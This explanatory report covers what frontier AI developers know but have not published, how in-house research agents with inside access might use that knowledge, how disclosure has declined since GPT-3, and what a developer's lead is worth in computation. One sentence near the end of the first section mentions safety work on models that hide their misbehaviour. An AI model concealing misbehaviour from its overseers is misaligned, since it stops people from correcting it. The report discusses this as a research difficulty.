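# Unpublished engineering knowledge at frontier AI developers and what their in-house research agents can do with it

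## What do AI developers know that they have not published?

Unpublished know-how is what a company knows about building, training, testing or running AI models but has not made public. Much of it belongs to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies publish less about their methods than they did around 2020. They have also begun to give research and engineering work to their own AI systems, called in-house research agents. These agents often have inside access, meaning permission to read the company's code, documents, messages and experiment records, so they may see methods that appear in no paper or textbook.

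Outsiders cannot inspect a frontier developer's files. Smaller developers that publish almost everything, including their mistakes, give the clearest picture of what those files probably contain. Their models trail the frontier, and a company with far more chips and staff will have knowledge that these groups have never needed. But as far as outsiders can tell, the stages of the work are the same.

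### How a model is made

Developers start work on a large language model by collecting web pages, program code, scientific papers and, increasingly, text written by other models. They then discard much of it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes starting with 245 billion raw web pages and keeping 97 billion after removing only exact duplicates. Deciding what to discard next takes know-how. Reflection found that a widely used set of published filters would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its selected web pages on mathematics, code and science, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. A team that copied those filters would lose this material and might never notice.

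In the next stage, pretraining, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more likely. The average error is called the loss. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a fully open release by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 375 billion weights and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining uses most of the computation, so it is too expensive to run several times with different settings. Developers instead test settings on small models and extrapolate to larger ones, which is difficult. The K2 Team projected that the data mix that did best in its models of 1.5 billion weights would be the worst of three candidates at 32 billion.

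Reflection sets out one way of extrapolating. It trains a "ladder" of models with roughly 0.3 to 6 billion active weights (those in use for any one token) and fits a curve to the results:

L(C) = a·C^b + c

Here C is the computation spent, L is the loss reached, c is the loss that no amount of computation gets below, and b is negative. Suppose a proposed change to the recipe reaches loss L with computation C. Reading the curve backwards gives the computation that the old recipe would have needed for the same loss, and dividing that by C gives the compute efficiency of the change:

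CE = (1/C) · ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

A value of 1.10 means the old recipe would have needed 10 per cent more computation. Reflection treats differences of 5 per cent or less as noise, and it learned little from models with fewer than half a billion active weights. Anyone can now use the formula, but the only way to get the fitted constants and the list of changes that passed or failed is to run the ladder.

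A freshly pretrained model can reliably do little except continue text. Later training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers show it worked examples, train it on judgements by people or other models of which of two answers is better, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reflection ran its main reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips and generated over 100 million attempts. The know-how here lies in choosing the tasks, scoring them so that the model cannot score well without doing them properly, and deciding the order of training. When the K2 Team trained its smallest model on mathematics by this method, the model's outputs became much less varied, and the team worked around this by alternating mathematics with programming.

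Developers evaluate their models throughout this work, and alongside it they do a good deal of safety research, which aims to make models behave as intended and to detect and limit harm when they do not. Part of the skill of evaluation is knowing which tests to distrust. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long account of how the company trained its small model SmolLM3, describes a bug that deleted every system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the later training data. The team found the bug by chatting with a half-finished model, after benchmark scores had failed to reveal it.

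The last stage is serving, which means running the finished model for users at an affordable cost. For example, developers store the weights at lower precision, or use a small model to draft tokens that the large one then checks. Much of the know-how at this stage is about particular chips and the software that drives them.

### Four kinds of know-how

Recipes and settings are the easiest kind of unpublished knowledge to picture. Reflection gives its model's peak learning rate as 7.63701912 × 10⁻⁴. The learning rate governs how far each update moves the model's weights. A frontier developer has thousands of such values in configuration files a few lines long. An agent with inside access can read them immediately, but the files seldom record why anyone chose them.

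The second kind is the code and infrastructure that split a model across thousands of chips, feed it data and restart it after a failure. The code is also text, and an agent can run it as well as read it. Its value depends little on its length. One trillion tokens into the SmolLM3 run, Hugging Face noticed that the new model was doing worse than a predecessor about half its size. The training software had split the model across pairs of chips and given both halves the same random seed, so their starting weights were correlated. The fix took a handful of lines, and the team restarted the run from the beginning. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking for government help against industrial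 espionage and gave no example, so the figure is not a measurement. But the SmolLM3 bug makes it plausible that a few lines can determine whether a very expensive run succeeds.

Developers also have records of their experiments, including the failures. Marin, a project that trains models entirely in the open, keeps such records in a tidy form. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* gives each experiment a discussion page, a set of charts and a short verdict, such as "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." (z-loss is a penalty that helps to keep training stable.) An agent could read this easily. It could also read less tidy records, such as a folder of loss curves with no note of what anyone was testing, but would learn less from them. Such records can still cover most of what happened in training. In the first phase of pretraining the K2 Team's largest model, 184 of 267 sudden jumps in the loss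 happened on stretches of training that the team later discarded. Someone who studied only the history of the finished model would miss them. The K2 Team adds that the makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, rarely release the data and decisions behind them.

Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. When the SmolLM3 loss curve looked noisier than usual, the team remembered a bug from a few years earlier, in which the software had shuffled documents but not the sequences inside a batch, and this helped them find the problem. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, say that monitoring large training runs relies on heuristics and on-the-fly interventions. An agent cannot read tacit knowledge directly, but some of it ends up in chat messages and code comments, and people sometimes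 write it up, as Hugging Face did.

### Weights and context

A language model can use knowledge from its training, which is stored in its weights, and from its context, which is the text it can read during a task. The context includes the request, the files the model has opened, and the output of commands it has run. The model can use anything in its context without being retrained.

A model trained on public text normally doesn't learn information that is missing from that text. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights only to improve its predictions of the training text. If a company's learning rate appears nowhere in that text, learning it would not improve any prediction. The model may still suggest a sensible value, because papers report learning rates for many other models, but this would be a guess from common practice, not based on the company's own tests.

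According to its model card, Marin's 32-billion-parameter model was, to its developers' knowledge, trained on no data from after July 2024. Its training run got into serious trouble in 2025, so its weights cannot contain an account of that trouble or how it was fixed. Anyone who wants the model to discuss these events has to put an account of them in its context.

There are exceptions. Former employees talk, documents leak, and a company can train a model on its internal files, in which case the model learns some of what was never made public.

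Context is also limited. Reflection's model can take in a million tokens at once, but several of the K2 Team's runs lasted 1.1 million steps, so a log with even one number per step would not fit. Agents therefore rely on retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and places those most likely to be relevant in the context. The agent sees only what the search finds, and it needs general knowledge in its weights to understand those documents.

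### An invented example: a training run that goes wrong

Suppose a developer is pretraining a very large model. The loss has been falling slowly towards 1.8, but at step 140,000 it jumps to 6. Monitoring software reloads the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and resumes training. Forty steps later, the loss jumps again.

The engineers spend nine days trying to stop the jumps. They skip a file in the data that repeats one token for pages, but the next jump comes 600 steps later. They cap the size of each update, which makes the jumps smaller. Halving the learning rate stops the jumps, but the model then learns too slowly to finish on schedule. One engineer adds a penalty on very large outputs from the model's layers, which has no effect. Two days later, a colleague discovers that the setting for the penalty's strength never reached the code that runs across many machines, where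 it had defaulted to zero. She corrects four lines, the team restarts from 3,000 steps earlier, and the run finishes without another jump.

A year later the company publishes a paper and mentions this episode in one sentence, reporting that it observed instability during pretraining and removed it with a penalty on layer outputs. Readers learn a useful remedy but nothing else about the episode.

Real papers vary in how much of this they report. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two techniques that kept a very large run stable, notes that going back to an earlier checkpoint did not stop the jumps from recurring, and leaves open why the techniques work. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives more detail. It reports that the team had not seen the instability in smaller models, and it lists remedies they tried and rejected, including one that worked but slowed training by about 5 per cent.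 The team settled on a penalty much like the invented one. Even so, Tunstall says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, a lecture drawing on the same experience as Hugging Face's playbook, that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

Much more survives inside the invented company. The run logs hold the loss and the size of the updates at every step, so an agent could check whether anything gave warning of the jumps. The K2 Team did this with its own logs and found that the size of the gradient, from which the algorithm computes each update, was informative only in the last ten steps before a jump. The same logs contain a stretch in which the software resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times, until the team went back further. The company also has the exact code change, which suggests that any other setting that passes through the same code could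 also be defaulting to zero. The record of failed fixes could save the next team most of the nine days.

That record could also mislead. Its entry for the penalty read "no effect" for two days, and unless somebody corrected it, an agent that retrieves the entry will wrongly conclude that the penalty, which eventually fixed the problem, does not work. The correction may exist only in the chat thread, along with the wrong guesses, the arguments over what to try next, and the colleague's message that she had found something odd. Even the thread probably does not include her reason for opening that file.

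Marin's 32-billion-weight run is close to a public example of this. According to the project's retrospective, the Marin team capped the gradients more tightly from about step 56,400 and began to clip unusually large updates at about step 72,200, though it accidentally switched the clipping off for a few thousand steps. The team also rebuilt the internal state of the optimizer, the algorithm that computes the updates, and then changed to a different optimizer, but each change helped only briefly. At step 80,000 the team added QK-Norm, a rescaling operation inside the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, and the jumps disappeared.

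The team's informal working note, *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, is closer to a chat thread. It reports that some outsiders had called the run doomed while others thought it fine, and says "I dunno why" about the jump from which the loss did not recover. The loss caught up after about 10 billion tokens according to the retrospective, but after about 6.5 billion according to the note. An agent with both documents in its context would have to decide which figure to believe. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one person kept the run going on most days, so that person may have been the only one who knew whatever was not written down.

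An in-house agent that meets the invented company's next unstable run could read everything except what was in the colleague's mind. It is an open question whether such access gives agents the knowledge that public text lacks, and whether it does so equally for safety research and for capabilities research, the work of making models more able or cheaper to train and run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams, and they suggest that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. In the invented run, everyone could see from the loss curve when the repair had worked, but a team trying to stop a model from hiding its misbehaviour has no such curve.

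## How much less do frontier developers publish than in 2020?

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and described most of how OpenAI made it. The documents that now accompany leading models disclose very little about how they were made. Other companies and research groups publish a great deal, so a reader in 2026 can learn more about training large models in general than a reader in 2020 could, but much less about how developers made the best ones.

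### Three documents compared

The GPT-3 paper has a table that lists the number and width of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. The largest, GPT-3 itself, has 96 layers and was trained in batches of 3.2 million tokens at a learning rate of 0.6 × 10⁻⁴. Another table breaks down the training data. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 60 per cent of the mix, and the rest came from a second web collection, two collections of books, and Wikipedia. OpenAI also gives the number of times it went through each source. It admits that a bug in its filter left some benchmark questions in the training data, and that retraining would have cost too much.

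These figures reveal the scale of the run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens come to roughly 3.15 × 10²³ operations. (OpenAI charted the totals as well.)

Even this paper had large gaps. OpenAI did not release the weights, the data or the training code, and it described the book collections only as "internet-based". It varied the model's size systematically, but it took the design mostly from GPT-2 and said little about alternatives.

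Three years later OpenAI withdrew nearly all of this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) identifies GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and mentions public and licensed data and later training on human feedback. It then rules out any further detail about size, hardware, computation, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". One piece of method survived. Using the same form of curve as Reflection's, fitted to models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. But the horizontal axis of the chart counts computation in multiples of GPT-4's own total. Readers can see that the method worked, and they cannot recover the amount. (OpenAI came back to such charts in November 2026, when it released loss figures for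 its later base models.)

The 2026 document is Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card, which is a report on how a developer tested a model for abilities and risks. It is 319 pages long, according to TheZvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The section on training data and process takes up less than a page, since Anthropic's table of contents lists both it and the next section as starting on page 12. Anthropic describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

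| | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) | Claude Fable 5 card (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 175 billion weights, with layer counts and widths | Withheld | Not given |
| Data | Five sources, with token counts and shares | "Public" and "licensed" | Public, private and synthetic |
| Computation | Totals and type of chip | Withheld | Not given |
| Training settings | Batch size and learning rate for eight models | Withheld | Not given |
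| Ablations (tests that remove or change one component) | Eight model sizes; few tests of the design | Exam scores with and without training on human feedback | Scores with and without safety classifiers |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a system card and a research paper serve different purposes. The Claude card has far more about risks and safeguards than the GPT-3 paper. But Anthropic did not publish the missing technical details elsewhere. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's number of parameters (weights), architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

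Laws and product launches still bring out a few details. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists more than 1 million hours each of audio and video, the top band on the form. OpenAI also said that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, but readers can't calculate the total computation without knowing how long the training run lasted. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks developers to publish that total for every model, since they already know it and their chief executives keep promising openness.

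### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Three documents are a small sample, and two come from one company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 companies and scores each on 100 yes-or-no questions about its flagship model: 34 on the resources and methods used to build it, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and what policies apply. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled the other six with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

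The mean score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. The 2025 score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and the team made several of the others stricter. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In 2024 those reports had contained new information on an average of 16.6 questions per company, so part of the rise, and probably part of the fall, came from changes in companies' willingness to submit them.

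Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation in 2024, about 6 × 10²³ operations, but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Wan and colleagues also found that fewer companies than before described the stages of training and the purpose of each.

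The 34 questions on resources and methods are the most relevant to engineering know-how. Companies averaged 9.2 points on them. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored at most 3, while IBM scored all 34. Wan and colleagues infer from IBM's ability to answer everything that disclosure is largely a matter of choice, but IBM had less to lose by disclosing.

IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, and few rivals would want to copy the model. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about computation for the models thought to have used the most of it.

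None of the index's 100 questions covers ablations or failed experiments, so a company could score 100 without publishing either.

Five of the 13 companies release the weights of their flagship models, and on average they score higher than the rest. Of the five, IBM and AI21 Labs score well, but Meta, DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) are all in the bottom half. For its R1 model, DeepSeek earned three of the four points for information about the model itself, but only one of the five for the properties of its data, which it got for stating the quantity. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can inspect the number and shape of its layers, but the weights do not include a list of the training documents or of the earlier runs that failed.

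No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate annual survey, only repeats that transparency declined in 2025.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Scores like these can't account for papers that researchers wrote but never released. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder, based on accounts from seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and certain papers had to wait six months (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes the embargoed papers as strategically sensitive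 work on generative AI.

A six-month embargo by itself would do the public little harm, because a model trained a year later could still learn from the paper. Papers that never come out are a greater loss, and the Financial Times's sources described some of those too. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the sources said the company had held back work in which Google's models did badly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. The latter could include safety research. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 both use its design.

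DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. The account rests on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the company knows how many papers the review has delayed or stopped. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, confirmed the general direction when he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that because of commercial pressure some work "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". He called this a shame but understandable.

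People at other leading developers told Albergotti they disagreed, because staff change employers so quickly that the research might as well be public. Staff do move a lot. Nolan reports a Zeki Data analysis which found that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. But someone who carries a method from one company to another adds nothing to the public record, so rivals may learn it within months while university researchers and models trained only on public text do not.

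### Why developers withhold, and why some publish

The two reasons OpenAI gave for secrecy in 2023, competition and safety, justify withholding different things. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the weights of a dangerous model, because anyone who has them can run it. It is a weaker reason to withhold a learning rate, which helps only those who can afford to train a large model, mostly competitors. A broader safety argument does apply to learning rates, because published methods speed up every developer, including careless ones. But a company protecting its commercial interests would withhold the same details, so outsiders cannot tell from the secrecy alone which reason motivated it.

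Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, as a reason for developers not to disclose their training data. This may explain why companies that release their models' weights still don't list their data sources.

Between 2020 and 2022, before GPT-4, developers of models similar to GPT-3 usually published the architecture and settings but withheld the training code, data and weights. Google, for example, described its PaLM model in a paper but did not release it. Concern about misuse was part of the reason for caution at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. NVIDIA released the code for its Megatron model without the weights, which suited its business because it sells the chips on which others would run the code.

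Some groups reacted against the secrecy. Meta gave outside researchers the weights of its OPT-175B model in 2022, arguing that restricted access was holding back work on the flaws of such models. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, based the settings of its own 20-billion-weight model on those in the GPT-3 paper because it could not afford to search for better ones. Developers had been more willing to share these settings than any other part of the recipe, but OpenAI stopped sharing them in 2023.

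Secrecy may also make it harder for companies to keep researchers, who like to publish. Zeki's founder told Nolan that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its tighter publication rules. In the spring of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. The rules don't account for all of the change, since current and former employees also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

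### Who still publishes the recipe

Microsoft declined to take part in the 2025 index, but in June 2026 it published Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, one of the most detailed accounts of a large training run by any big American company. The model has about a trillion weights, of which roughly 35 billion are active for each token. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens with about 8,000 chips, and added 3.55 trillion tokens in a later phase. By the same rule of thumb, counting only active weights, the two phases took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, some 22 times as many as GPT-3. Like the GPT-3 paper, the report has a table of dimensions for models of eight sizes.

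It also contains tests of the design, which the GPT-3 paper mostly lacked. MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers hold many small sub-networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Microsoft put experts in every other layer and compared this with putting them in every layer. It used nearly the same efficiency measure as Reflection, on which a candidate that scores above 1 beats the existing design. The better of two candidates scored 1.03 when Microsoft counted arithmetic operations but 0.82 when it counted training time, meaning that the existing design would match it in 82 per cent of the time. A team that counted only operations could easily have picked the slower layout.

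The report also discloses a confusing result. When Microsoft compared ways to spread tokens evenly across the experts, the best method could depend on whether a full expert was allowed to drop tokens. The team changed its software so that experts never drop tokens.

Much of the design comes from other companies' publications. Microsoft credits Google's Gemma 3 for the arrangement of the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and NVIDIA for a way of compressing the data sent to the experts. It cites two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi team, for starting with an ordinary layer that has no experts. The exchange of ideas that Hassabis misses therefore continues. A good part of it now happens through technical reports on open-weight models, many of them written by Chinese developers.

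These reports have similar gaps in what they disclose about data and failed experiments. Microsoft lists the types of data it used (web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news), but not in enough detail for anyone to assemble the same collection. DeepSeek also disclosed little about R1's data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Coverage of failed experiments is uneven, and although a report may include a few instructive ones, as Microsoft's does, the developer chooses which to include. Microsoft adds every successful change to the baseline for the next round of tests, so its published design is the product of many rounds, and readers see only some of the experiments behind it.

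A few projects fill these gaps. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Marin and the K2 Team publish their logs, and Hugging Face's playbook describes the bugs the company ran into. OpenAI published nothing comparable about GPT-3 in 2020. But these projects cannot supply experience at the frontier. Some instabilities appear only in larger models, as the AliceAI team found, so a frontier developer will presumably meet ones that no public log contains.

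### Which knowledge became scarcer

The clearest decline is in what developers publish about their best models. In 2020 OpenAI published the size, data mix, computation and settings of its flagship model. In 2025 OpenAI and Google earned none of the index's four points for information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture, and Anthropic earned one.

Frontier developers hardly ever published their training code or records of failed experiments, so these have not become scarcer in public since 2020. But the amount held privately has surely grown, because a company that runs many more experiments than it did in 2020 and publishes the same negligible share of its failures accumulates far more unpublished knowledge.

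General knowledge of how to train a large model has grown. Someone starting today can copy a tested trillion-parameter design, read why its developers rejected an alternative, and study the complete logs of smaller runs that nearly failed. A language model can learn all of this from public text, including a respectable training recipe that is probably better than GPT-3's. But it can't learn from that text how its own developer's latest recipe differs from the public one, or which obvious improvements the company has already tried and abandoned.

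## How large is the advantage, and how long does it last?

Even a frontier developer can't say exactly how large an advantage its unpublished know-how gives it, because that depends on what its rivals know and have not published. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than its peers but cannot see their figures, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

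Outsiders have less evidence, but they can time how long rivals take to match a new model, estimate how much computation better methods save in that time, and note what a developer cuts from a report before publication. This evidence suggests a lead of about four months over the best open-weight models, equivalent to roughly twice the computation. Either figure could easily be off by a factor of two, and both include advantages unrelated to secrecy.

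### The lag of open-weight models

In *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights, by an average of four months since January 2026.

Models rarely all take the same tests, so Epoch AI uses an index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), that puts them on a single scale. The statistical method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). It treats a model's score on a benchmark as the result of the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope a, which is high if the benchmark separates slightly weaker models sharply from slightly stronger ones:

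score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, so two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that were tested on both sets of benchmarks. They did not have to assume anything about how capability grows with time or computation.

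The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a score on the scale and an open-weight model matching it. If an open-weight model released in May scores 150, and the first closed model to score 150 came out in January, the lag is four months. Epoch AI puts the gap between the best open and closed models on the same day at 8 points. Combined with a four-month lag, that gap would imply that the closed frontier was rising by about 2 points a month.

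Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was around three months. Its later estimates cover particular abilities. In September 2026 it found open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, and in October it put the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The gap may be widening, but the evidence is weak, because the overall estimate rose only from three months to four and the later estimates measure different things. They do suggest that a single average hides large differences between subjects.

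The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of secret methods, because companies that release weights have unpublished know-how too. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored in the bottom half of the transparency index. A team that relied entirely on published methods would presumably be further behind. The fully open models from Marin or the K2 Team would make a better comparison, although those groups have far fewer chips.

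### What four months is worth

Months are hard to compare with anything else a developer could buy, but estimates of algorithmic progress make it possible to convert them into computation. Ho and colleagues put the recent gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year, so a model trained a year later needs about a sixth of the computation to reach the same capability. If efficiency grows by a factor r each year, then m months of progress are worth

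r^(m/12)

and four months at the sixfold rate are worth 6^(4/12), or about 1.8. A developer whose methods are four months out of date would need 1.8 times the computation to get the same result.

This advantage is not very large. About six changes would produce it if each were worth 10 per cent on the measure of compute efficiency that Reflection uses to judge changes to its recipe, and if their effects multiplied. A rival with enough money could match the advantage by renting more chips.

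However, the yearly rate is very uncertain. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, covering pretraining from 2012 to 2023, found a gain of about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from a research institute that works on AI risk, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation so far. This is arguably the right rate for a company that is trying to catch up, since it measures how quickly the computation needed for an existing capability falls. But a critic replying on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that the makers of those two models used enormous amounts of computation to compensate for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks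 like a huge improvement. The critic expected that the method would give something close to the older estimates if those two models were excluded.

The choice of rate matters about as much as the choice of lag:

| Gain in efficiency per year | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of a 4-month lead | Value of a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 times the computation | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
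| 16-fold | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 | 3.9 | 10.9 |

The value of a method also depends on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves 10 per cent of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Such a secret would be extremely valuable to another frontier developer but nearly worthless to a university group, which probably couldn't even confirm that it worked.

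Much of the progress behind these rates was public. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that draws on work by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes a huge part of the historical gain to the Transformer replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, in 2017 and 2018. It also mentions a 2022 correction to the accepted balance between model size and amount of training data. Google published the Transformer and DeepMind published the correction, so everyone could use both. The 1.8 therefore measures the value of having newer methods, whether or not they were secret.

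### Separating know-how from everything else

A developer can get a better model by using better methods or by using more computation. If L stands for the leader and F for the follower, the gap between them is roughly

total gap = (computation of L / computation of F) × (efficiency of L's methods / efficiency of F's methods)

Suppose the total gap is a factor of 1.8. (It would be larger if the leader's training runs also grew during the four months.) If the leader's training run was 1.8 times as large as the follower's, their methods are equally good and unpublished know-how accounts for none of the gap. If the runs were the same size, better methods account for all of it. If the leader used only half as much computation, its methods are 3.6 times as efficient. This calculation requires knowing how much computation each company used, which leading developers seldom publish.

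Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a partial answer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the training compute.

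In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, an outsider, promptly revised his guess about the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models. He had put it at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the output of about 50,000 chips, but now thinks the figure may be about a quarter of that. Assuming 25,000 chips halves the figure, and assuming that Anthropic used a more precise number format, in which each chip does half as many operations, halves it again. He also pointed out that McCandlish had spoken only of "most" of the year's Claude models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

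This correction is larger than the 1.8 that the conversion was supposed to measure, because outsiders who overestimate a model's computation by a factor of four underestimate the efficiency of its developer's methods by the same factor. The overestimate suggests that Anthropic owes more of its position to know-how, and less to its chips, than people had assumed. Anthropic has an obvious interest in appearing efficient, but the disclosure was not simply self-promotion. McCandlish made it while arguing that regulators should cover models above 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, a change he expected to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

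Distillation also makes the lag look shorter than the gap in know-how. A company sends a rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The resulting model may do nearly as well on benchmarks, even though its developer has learned hardly anything about how to produce such a model from scratch.

Developers also have stronger models than the ones they have released. Epoch AI can only date a capability from when outsiders can test it. If a closed developer has a model for two months longer before release than an open-weight developer does, a measured lag of four months is really six. At sixfold a year, a six-month lead is equivalent to 2.4 times the computation. In-house agents can also run on those unreleased models, so the company benefits from its lead before the public sees any sign of it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*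 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) says that one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that its rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump, but that the acceleration is clear when the internal models are included.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The internal results that Mowshowitz mentions come from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the investigation and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.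 According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the amount of computation used for training in each area, benchmark scores of internal models, the company's own analyses of how much AI helped, and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers in the index, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested this could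 be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the result doesn't measure the company's lead over other developers. But faster progress would make a lead of a given length worth more. If methods improve twice as fast as before, one year brings what used to take two, so a sixfold yearly gain becomes 6², or 36-fold. A four-month lead is then worth 36^(4/12), or about 3.3 times the computation. This assumes that the acceleration comes entirely from better methods and will last.

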